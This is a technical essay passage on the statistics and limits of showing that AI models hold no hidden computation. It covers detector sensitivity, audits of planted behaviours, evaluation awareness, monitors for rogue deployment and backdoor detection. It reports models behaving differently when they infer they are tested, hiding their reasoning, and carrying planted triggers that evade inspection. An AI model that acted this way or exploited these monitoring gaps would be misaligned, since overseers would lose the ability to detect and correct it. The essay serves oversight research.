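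If a share $p$ of a model's conversations contain the hidden computation, the chance that $n$ independent conversations contain none is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So zero cases in $n$ conversations give a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$. A real detector also misses cases. The formula in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* allows for this, and for a detector with sensitivity $s$ and no false positives it reduces to

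$$(1 - sp)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

If a perfect detector finds nothing in 3,000 transcripts, the search rules out the hidden computation occurring in more than 0.1% of conversations. If the detector catches only 20% of cases, the same result rules out only rates above 0.5%. A model that handles a million conversations a day could then still run the hidden computation in 5,000 of them.

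*REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus* uses the same reasoning to plan a coronavirus survey in England. It says that 476 negative tests in one local authority, at 65% sensitivity, would exclude a prevalence above 1.2%. The formula above gives 1.0%. The paper's figure is about what a two-sided 95% interval would give, which is a slightly stricter standard.

The number of clean transcripts needed grows quickly as the rate falls:

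| Rate to rule out | Perfect detector | 50% sensitivity | 20% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 6 million | 15 million |

A probe will rarely flag nothing in 3,000 transcripts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about 30 harmless ones. If a reviewer checks the flags and rejects them all, $s$ must be the combined sensitivity of the probe and the reviewer. If the probe catches half the cases and the reviewer recognises 40% of those, their combined sensitivity is 20%. If nobody can check the flags, the overseer can only compare their number with the number expected from false alarms. Thirty flags would then rule out only rates of real cases above about 1.9%, even if the overseer knew the false-alarm rate exactly.

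The limit also gives little information about rates below it. At 20% sensitivity, a clean result on 3,000 transcripts is over 200 times less likely if the true rate is 1% than if it is 0.1%, but only about a quarter less likely at 0.1% than at 0.05%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that, with at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result shifts the odds between a given rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two if the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. That figure refers to detected cases, so for a detector with 20% sensitivity the corresponding true rate is about 7 in 100,000. Below that rate, improving the detector helps more than adding a few thousand transcripts.

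### What counts as one sample

The formula assumes independent samples, and transcripts often come in families. If an overseer draws 3,000 transcripts from 300 tasks, ten per task, a model that is clean on one attempt at a task will probably be clean on the next. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of transcripts per family and $\rho$ is the correlation within a family. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the 3,000 transcripts are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones, and the limit at 20% sensitivity rises from 0.5% to 0.95%. With 25 transcripts per family, it rises to 1.7%. Kaur calls this a first approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

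Tokens or tool calls from one conversation are even less independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe that detects when AI agents are about to leak information. If alarms on 5% of calls had been independent, about 69% of episodes would have had at least one, but only 59% did because the alarms clustered in the same episodes. An overseer who reads a million tokens from 3,000 conversations should still use a sample size of 3,000 or fewer.

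Published results often leave the unit unclear. The model card for Claude 2 reported a harmful response on four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can't use those figures to calculate the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users.

### Real use and rare triggers

Finding nothing on test prompts doesn't limit how often a computation runs in real use unless something links the test prompts to real ones. The computation could run on inputs that are common among users but almost absent from the test. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had a text similarity score of about 0.18 with each other and less than 0.06 with the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, and real attacks may resemble the benchmarks more closely.

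Evaluation awareness widens the gap. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The subtraction only partly removed the awareness, so even 8% may be too low. Adding more test prompts would not have corrected the original 0%. Where privacy rules allow, running the detectors on a random sample of recorded conversations avoids this error.

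A random sample of real use can still miss a rare trigger. If the computation runs only when a prompt contains a certain password, and nobody in the sample used it, the search can't detect the computation, however sensitive the method is. The 3/(*ns*) limit still holds as an average over ordinary traffic, but it doesn't apply to someone who knows the password and uses it every time.

Several groups have tried to estimate rates that are too low to sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each query produces an unwanted behaviour, and find that the highest probability in a sample rises predictably with the number of queries. This lets them forecast for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes splitting a rare event into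 stages. For example, a chance of one in a million becomes six stages of one in ten, each of which a researcher can estimate from a modest sample. Both approaches need some sign that an input is getting closer to the event, which a password doesn't give because an almost correct password does nothing.

Researchers can also search for rare cases directly. To provide a reliable reference for checking such searches, *PosteriorBench* (2026) sampled 50 million responses from a small Qwen model for each of 20 prompts and labelled them for seven behaviours, such as using a profane word. It evaluates methods that train the model on responses showing the behaviour, use a system prompt written to encourage it, or steer the model's activations. These methods can produce examples far sooner than ordinary sampling would. But their samples don't come from normal use, so the formula can't be applied when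 such a search finds nothing.

### Why high explained variance is weak evidence

Some tools report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which does not measure how completely they capture what a model represents. The autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reach an FVE of up to 0.8, but a simple calculation shows why this doesn't mean they capture 80% of what the model represents.

Take an activation with 5,000 dimensions and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, so that the noise has a total variance of $5{,}000\,\sigma^2$. Now add a yes-or-no signal along one direction, $+3\sigma$ for yes and $-3\sigma$ for no, with both equally common. The signal adds a variance of $9\sigma^2$, and its share of the total is

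$$\frac{9}{5{,}000 + 9} \approx 0.18\%$$

A probe that reads this direction and separates the two cases at zero makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 0.1% of the time. Yet the signal makes up less than 0.2% of the variance, so omitting it from a reconstruction would lower the FVE by only 0.0018.

The unexplained 20% of the variance could contain more than a hundred such signals, and any of them could be a judgement like "this is a test". The fraction of variance explained (FVE) would have to exceed 0.998 to rule out, on its own, the complete loss of one signal.

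Rare signals account for even less of the variance. If the answer is "yes" on a share $q$ of inputs, the signal's variance is $36\,q(1-q)\,\sigma^2$. For one input in a thousand, this is about 0.0007% of the total. Training a tool only to minimize squared error barely penalizes it for dropping a signal this small, although an overseer may care about that signal more than anything else in the activation.

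Real activations are noisier in some directions than in others. In a direction with little noise, three standard deviations is a short distance, so a signal there could take up an even smaller share of the variance. A small share of the variance can still have most of the effect, as the J-space shows. The calculation shows only what a reconstruction could omit. To find out whether a particular reconstruction omits a signal that a probe can already read, the overseer can run the same probe on the reconstructed activations. If the probe's accuracy falls to chance, the tool has lost that signal, whatever its FVE.

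### What the search covered

A limit on the rate applies only to what the detector could have found. Anyone who reports a clean result should therefore state at least these five things:

| Coverage | What to state | Example of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Every layer read, and with which tool | Autoencoders two thirds of the way up a reward-seeking model named its biases but never mentioned reward models |
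| Token positions | Which parts of the prompt and answer, and how they were chosen | A sample of 50 tokens per transcript can skip a brief suspicion |
| Inputs | Their source, number and grouping, and whether they were tests or real use | A probe caught a model's lies about a cloud provider to enterprise users but not to free users |
| Concept vocabulary | The words, features or labels that could have produced a detection | The J-lens has no single entry for "blackmail" |
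| Decoder type | Linear or not, and whether it combines layers and tokens | On Kimi K3's sabotage task, linear probes scored well below probes that combined many layers and tokens |

The search's sensitivity belongs beside this list, along with the alarm threshold used to measure it. Without these details, readers can't estimate how common evaluation awareness might be from the statement "We found no evidence of evaluation awareness." A more useful report could state that a linear probe for evaluation awareness at layer 40 was applied to every token of the answers in 3,000 conversations, drawn at random from one month's traffic, and produced no alarm that survived review. It could add that the probe and the reviewers together caught 20% of planted cases, so the rate of evaluation awareness in that month's traffic is probably below 0.5%, if natural cases are as easy to detect as planted ones.

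The list also shows which part of the search to extend. Searching ten times as many conversations won't help if the signal is at a layer nobody read.

### Measuring misses on planted models

Sensitivity is the hardest number to obtain, because nobody has a list of the natural cases that a detector missed. Researchers can get such a list by planting cases themselves, provided that the searchers don't know which models have them, as in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging games. The test must also include clean models, because otherwise a team that reported a hidden behaviour in every model would get a perfect score.

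Small tests measure a team's sensitivity imprecisely. A team that finds all ten planted behaviours might still have a true sensitivity of only 74%, because a team with that sensitivity would find all ten about 5% of the time. If a team finds 14 of 20, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 46% to 88%. An overseer who wants a cautious limit should use the lower end of that interval in the formula.

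The same tests help with a question that a rate can't answer, namely whether a model has a hidden aim at all. Let $q_1$ be the chance that an investigation reports an aim when the model has one, and $q_0$ the chance that it reports one when the model doesn't. A clean verdict multiplies the odds of a hidden aim by

$$\frac{1 - q_1}{1 - q_0}$$

In one of Kaur's illustrations, $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, and a clean verdict divides the odds by nine. If $q_0$ is 0.85, a clean verdict lowers the odds by only a third, because the investigators accuse most models whether or not they are clean. The best tool on AuditBench found the planted behaviour in 58% of runs. Even if investigators using it never accused a clean model, and could tell their right guesses from their wrong ones, a failed search would lower a 50% suspicion only to about 30%. An investigation counts as one trial, however many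 questions the investigators asked, because each question depended on earlier answers.

Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models suitable for such tests, but almost none report how often their procedures succeed on them. Success rates from these tests should also be adjusted downward, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces in the activations, so a detector will probably catch more planted behaviours than natural ones. Real sensitivity would be lower still if the model recognised the audit and changed its behaviour. Nobody knows how large this adjustment should be, and it could easily exceed the statistical margin.

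### Methods that miss the same cases

An overseer may hope to make up for weak detectors by using several. Suppose each of two methods misses 30% of cases. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 9%. But suppose that 20% of cases are invisible to both, perhaps because both read the same layer, and that each misses an eighth of the rest at random. Each still misses 30% by itself. Together they miss

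$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.125^2 \approx 21\%$$

Ten independent methods of this quality would miss about six cases in a million. Ten that share the blind spot would still miss 20%.

Different methods can easily share blind spots like this. Probes, lenses and activation readers can only detect computation that is active on the input, so all three miss dormant knowledge. Two activation readers trained on the same data may make the same guesses. Kaur describes a more general case, in which a model follows one policy for everything it classifies as a test. All the test results then depend on that policy and together can't provide more information about the model than the policy does, so twenty clean benchmarks might amount to one piece of evidence.

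Combining methods helps more when they fail for different reasons. Prefilling can reach dormant knowledge, and a probe can work on a model that has nothing to put into words. The overseer should still measure the combination directly, by running every method on the same planted cases and counting those that all of them miss. The number of missed cases also depends on the rule for combining the methods. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, one arrangement stops an agent only if both the probe and a second detector raise an alarm. This reduces false alarms, but the pair misses every case that either detector misses.

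### Keeping some detectors out of training

A detector's measured sensitivity can also become outdated when developers train a model against it, because the training can make the internal signals it reads less readable. There is still a case for using detectors in training, and *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* expresses the hope that sufficiently robust ones could help to produce aligned models. Developers should keep some detectors out of training for the final check, preferably ones that work differently from those used in training. A report of a clean result should state which detectors the developer held back. If the developer used all of them in training, the old sensitivity figures no longer support the limit, and someone has to measure sensitivity again on the new model.

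### Practice in late 2026

Anthropic already runs monitors in production that translate a model's activations into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. When they find nothing, the result should therefore count only as supporting evidence.

The alternative, reading what models write, seems to be becoming less effective. According to the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, which Lindsey cites, that model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A text monitor that caught most planted cases in an older model may catch fewer in these newer models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring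 techniques as poorly understood.

Outside assessors have gained much better access over the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That access is enough to check for misbehaviour that a model writes about, but not for computation it doesn't put into words. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

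Readers outside the company still see much less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. That assessment was about the speed of AI research, but similar redactions in a report on a search that found nothing could remove the sample size or the search's sensitivity, and readers would be unable to check the reported limit.

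Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems and has announced a pilot with OpenAI, proposes that assessors test a developer's specific claims (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*). The first claim is that monitors run everywhere the developer uses its models internally. The second is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred. An assessor can check the first from the developer's records, but has to plant test cases to check the second, because the records can't show which incidents the monitors missed.

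## Which guarantees of completeness are possible

An overseer whose search finds nothing can put a limit on how often a hidden computation runs, but can't rule it out. To rule it out, the overseer would need a guarantee that the search was complete. "We missed nothing" could mean that the search found:

- every computation in the model;
- everything that a stated class of decoders, such as linear probes, can read from the activations;
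- everything that changes the output by more than a set amount on a stated set of inputs;
- everything that could make the model break a stated safety rule.

Nobody can establish the broadest of these claims, even for a tiny network. Researchers have established versions of the others, but only for small models, named concepts or tested inputs.

### Every computation whatever

"Every computation" is well defined only once someone specifies how a network may encode a computation. To test whether a network runs a given algorithm, researchers match each of the algorithm's variables to part of an activation using an *alignment map*, a function that converts activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They then swap that part between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's output would.

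Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map may be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activation and that every output can be reached from every layer. Each activation then identifies its input, so the map can work like a lookup table, returning whatever value the algorithm would hold for that input. After a swap, the map can supply an activation that leads to the required output.

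The team also found such maps by training them. Its test sentences described one of two named people giving something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. In Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, a flexible map fitted this algorithm perfectly even when the weights were still random. An untrained network can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the algorithm. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the largest model was fully trained.

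The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In another task, one algorithm never fitted more than about 50% of the time, probably because the map was too small. Still, with no restriction on encodings, a complete list of a model's computations would contain nearly every algorithm consistent with its behaviour, so an overseer would learn nothing from finding "checks whether this is a test" on it.

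Restricting the encodings doesn't leave a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, or part that connects inputs to the output, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but preferring simpler explanations never narrowed them to one.

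Even if an explanation fits a network perfectly, a different one may fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. But it matters to an overseer who asks whether a variable such as "this is a test" is part of the computation, because one valid explanation may include that variable and another may not.

### Everything a stated decoder can read

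Fixing a class of decoders makes the question definite, as $\mathcal{V}$-information does for a single property. For linear probes and one named yes-or-no concept, the overseer can even get a simple guarantee. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average activations with and without the concept, and $q$ the share of inputs that have it. The covariance between the activation $h$ and the label $y$ is

$$\text{Cov}(h, y) = q(1-q)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

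If a layer's average activation is the same for examples with the concept and examples without it, no direction in the activation correlates with the concept. A linear probe fitted with least squares or logistic loss then does no better than a constant guess. Comparing the two averages therefore shows, up to sampling error, whether such a probe could detect the concept at that layer. The test works for a model of any size, provided the overseer has labelled examples.

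The guarantee can't extend from one concept to "everything readable". Suppose each activation has 4,096 numbers and the overseer collects 4,097 prompts. Unless the activations all lie on a single hyperplane, every yes-or-no labelling of those prompts has a linear classifier that produces it. There are $2^{4097}$ labellings, a number with more than 1,200 digits, and nearly all are meaningless. Saving the raw activations would preserve all this information, but the overseer would learn nothing about it.

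A list of named concepts avoids this problem, but the guarantee still covers only linear encodings. A more flexible decoder can detect non-linear ones, but it may compute the concept itself rather than read it from the model. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose how flexible a decoder should be.

### Everything that affects the output

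The overseer can avoid the question of encodings by considering only effects. If a computation affects no output, deleting it changes nothing, however the model encoded it. Let $M$ be the model and $M'$ a copy that keeps only the parts the overseer has explained. The explanation is complete for a set of inputs $X$, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

$$D\big(M(x),\, M'(x)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

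where $D$ measures the difference between the two models' output probabilities. Anything missing from $M'$ then has almost no effect on those inputs. An exact copy of the model would pass this test too, so the overseer must also understand what $M'$ contains. The inputs also need to include later turns of the conversation, because a result that sits idle during one answer may shape the next.

In practice, researchers check completeness with a replacement test, in which they ablate or patch the unexplained parts and measure how much the output changes. Testing parts one at a time isn't enough, because backup components can make each part look dispensable. Removing parts together can also mislead, because their effects can cancel. If one component adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though removing either one alone shifts it by 5.

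*Parameter decomposition* addresses both mistakes by testing many combinations, and it applies the test to the weights instead of the activations. Researchers write the full list of weights $\theta$ as a sum of components, $\theta = \sum_c P_c$, and look for a small set $A(x)$ of components that matter for each input $x$. All other components should be removable, fully or partly, in any combination:

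$$f\Big(x;\ \sum_{c \in A(x)} P_c + \sum_{c \notin A(x)} m_c P_c\Big) \approx f(x;\theta) \quad \text{for all } m_c \in [0,1]$$

Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's output with weights $\theta$, and $m_c$ is the share of component $c$ that remains. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced this requirement for toy networks. It can't be checked exhaustively in practice, because even 50 unneeded components have about $10^{15}$ on/off combinations, so the researchers tried random ones. The method also assumes that a network's mechanisms add up in its weights, which may not be true of large models.

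A later version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), scaled better but was still limited to small test cases. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extended the approach to a complete small language model, including its attention layers, which sparse autoencoders have handled poorly. The standard language model in this work has 67 million parameters, according to Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*. The method's developers think it is now more or less ready for models that people care about.

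Because the components add up to all the weights, any knowledge that the tested inputs never use must still be somewhere in the decomposition. But the method divides the weights and identifies which components matter by running the model on data, so it has little basis for separating a dangerous mechanism from useful rare knowledge if neither was active. A comment on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises the related worry that components behind deception could be rarely active on pretraining text and much more active after post-training.

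An overseer could delete every component that no tested input needed and deploy the smaller model. The deleted computation then can't run, even if nobody identified it. However, the model would also lose whatever else those components did, and deletion wouldn't help with a harmful computation that shares its weights with ordinary ones.

### Everything that could break a safety rule

A proof can cover inputs that nobody tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention layer, no MLP and 8,320 weights. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by running the model on all of them. That becomes impossible as inputs grow longer, so the team used its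 understanding of the models to write shorter proofs.

The models attend about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the one just below it, and then copy what they attend to. Their output depends on a weighted average of the numbers in the input. This let the team prove that if a model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the harder inputs made from the same numbers. The computer then has far fewer cases to check. Still shorter proofs replaced parts of the model with simpler approximations and assumed the worst about the errors:

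| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder error limits | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also approximate the direct path from input to output, crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

All five rows describe the same models, whose actual accuracy averages 99.92%. The gap between that figure and the guarantee is the accuracy that the proof fails to establish because it is short. For proofs of the same length, a more faithful explanation gave a tighter guarantee, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations from any method.

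The main obstacle to extending these guarantees to larger models is the way small errors combine. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of several matrices separately, every error was small, but a proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. That worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual total error, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but could add up to 100. With many layers, the worst case grows much faster than the typical one.

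More generally, deciding exactly whether any input makes a ReLU network produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, then $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ equals 1 only when both are 1, so a ReLU network can evaluate logical formulas. Exact verification is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether any values make a formula true. A violation is quick to check once found, but every known method for finding all violations can take exponentially long in the worst case. Particular networks may be much easier to verify.

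A proof also requires a formal statement of the safety rule. "Names the largest number" is easy to formalize, but "does not behave differently when it infers that it is unobserved" is not. A proof that the network's answers are accurate also doesn't rule out other computation that leaves those answers correct.

### Replacing proofs with estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to get around the worst-case problem. In 2021 it posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get a model to report the information it has when its trainers can't check the answer. If trainers reward answers that look right to them, the model may learn to report what a person would believe instead. Both ways of answering earn the same reward on every example the trainers can label correctly, so more such examples won't distinguish them.

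ARC now hopes to separate them by explaining why a model does well in training. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Someone who understood why the model's answers were accurate could predict that they would stop being accurate after release.

ARC wants explanations that are *heuristic arguments*, which are weaker than proofs. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection, and its estimate can then change. In the example of the hundred errors, a heuristic argument would estimate a total of about 10, while a proof must allow for 100. The estimate could be wrong if the errors are related.

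ARC measures its progress by comparing its estimates with random sampling, which is a demanding standard for averages but a poor one for rare events. *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that analysing a network's structure can always estimate its average output at least as well as running it on random inputs, with the same amount of computation. The analysis is allowed to use suitable extra information about the network.

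*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that beats that standard for networks with random weights. The method starts from a description of the distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. For example, if the input to a single ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output can be calculated directly as $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. For a full layer, the method tracks averages, covariances and higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

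The researchers tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 328,000 weights. The best versions of their method typically matched the accuracy of sampling with 10 to 100 times fewer operations. They did even better on rare events. They could estimate a probability of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using as much computation as 5,695 samples require. That many samples would usually contain no instance of the event.

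However, the method worked less well in deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers its most detailed version performed worse than sampling. The accuracy figures are averages over many random networks, so they don't guarantee an accurate estimate for any single network. Most importantly, training creates structure that the method doesn't track. In its account of the result, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), ARC calls random networks only the base case and expects trained ones to be much harder.

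### How small a fully understood model is

ARC's work on trained networks shows how much harder they are to explain completely. *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts a model as fully understood if an explanation makes its accuracy unsurprising. The bits of surprise in the explanation, plus those it leaves unexplained, should total no more than the bits of optimisation that went into choosing the weights.

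The smallest model in ARC's case study has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. Because it uses only ReLUs, its output is made of linear pieces, which ARC could check one by one. The signs and sizes of the weights accounted for 14 bits of surprise, comparisons between coefficients for 4, and a near-exact match between two pairs of coefficients for 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about what training had to supply. The error rate predicted from the explanation was about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

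The largest model that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters and handles three numbers. Its next test case has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of this model's 16 neurons do. For example, one holds the largest number seen before the latest step, or zero if all of them were negative. Most of the other 11 neurons have many more connections, and the approximation errors grow as the analysis reaches them. Although ARC could build its own network that solves the task with 99% accuracy, it couldn't explain the trained one. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match sampling on this model.

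The failure is informative because ARC set a much higher standard than most interpretability work does. A list of features can help an auditor without accounting for a model's accuracy. But if researchers can't fully explain a model with 432 parameters, nobody should read a list of features from a frontier model as a complete account of what it computes.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The plan assumes that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes certain random networks as a test case for a formal version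 of the first assumption.

### When a defender can detect a planted trigger

A backdoor is a useful worst case for an overseer, because someone has deliberately hidden it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the problem as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
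2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can inspect the function completely and sees the suspicious input, which makes the task easier than searching a model for a backdoor before anyone uses it. It also matters that the trigger is random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look exactly alike.

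The result depends on how flexible the class of functions is. Its *VC dimension*, $d$, is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For linear classifiers with 4,096 inputs and a constant, it is 4,097, which is why they could label that many prompts in any way. A defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

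where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If $d$ is 1,000 and the attacker may change one input in 10 million, the chance of failure is on the order of one in 10,000. The defender succeeds by repeatedly learning a fresh function from a few of the suspect function's answers. These samples will probably miss the changed inputs, so the fresh functions tend to give the normal answer on the trigger, and a majority vote exposes the difference. A rarer trigger is therefore easier to detect when it appears, although it is harder to find by sampling.

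The class matters even more when computing time is limited. If a computer can learn functions from the class efficiently, it can also defend the class efficiently. Decision trees, which answer a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, are even easier to defend when all inputs are equally likely. Few random inputs need a long series of questions, so the defender only has to check whether the given input does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, general programs can contain planted behaviour that even a defender who can inspect everything can't find efficiently.

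That result shows that no efficient method can work for every possible network, so any guarantee has to rely on something special about the model or how it was made. It doesn't show that ordinary training hides behaviour so well. Christiano and colleagues think their worst case is unlikely to arise by itself, though a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense. They warn against applying the learning-based defence to a deceptive model, because learning may be what made the model deceptive. Much like the depth check for decision trees, a better defence would find the mechanism in the model that detects when it is no longer in training.

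### Guarantees in late 2026 and how to extend them

The guarantees that researchers can give today cover very different sizes of model:

| What researchers can establish | For which models | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can't read a named concept at a given layer | Any size, with access to activations | Other concepts, encodings and inputs |
| A few components account for each output on tested inputs, approximately | About 67 million parameters | Untested inputs and combinations |
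| Accuracy is above a proven minimum on all inputs | 8,320 parameters | Rules that nobody can state formally |
| An explanation accounts fully for the accuracy | 10 parameters, and arguably 32 | Nearly every useful model |
| An estimate of rare outputs beats sampling | About 328,000 random weights | Trained networks |

Frontier models fall far outside the scope of every row except the first. For these models, an overseer can also put a statistical upper bound on how often a behaviour occurs and, if the developer discloses the architecture, an upper bound on opaque serial depth. Neither bound rules out a short inference that affects behaviour only on rare inputs.

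ARC expects that extending its estimates to trained networks will require "advice" that identifies the structure that training has created. The advice would start from the random network and change a little with every training step. If this worked, developers could train a model directly against an estimate of its rare failures, including failures that had never occurred in any sample. So far the researchers have tried such training only on tiny networks with random targets, where it was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method.

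Developers could also make models easier to explain. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained to work in simpler, more traceable steps. Fewer connections would leave fewer errors to combine in a proof and fewer components to test together. For models that already exist, the training history may be the most useful thing a developer can share. Christiano and colleagues note that the defender in their hardest case could easily find the trigger with information from the function's construction. An outside assessor who receives only the final weights doesn't have the training history.
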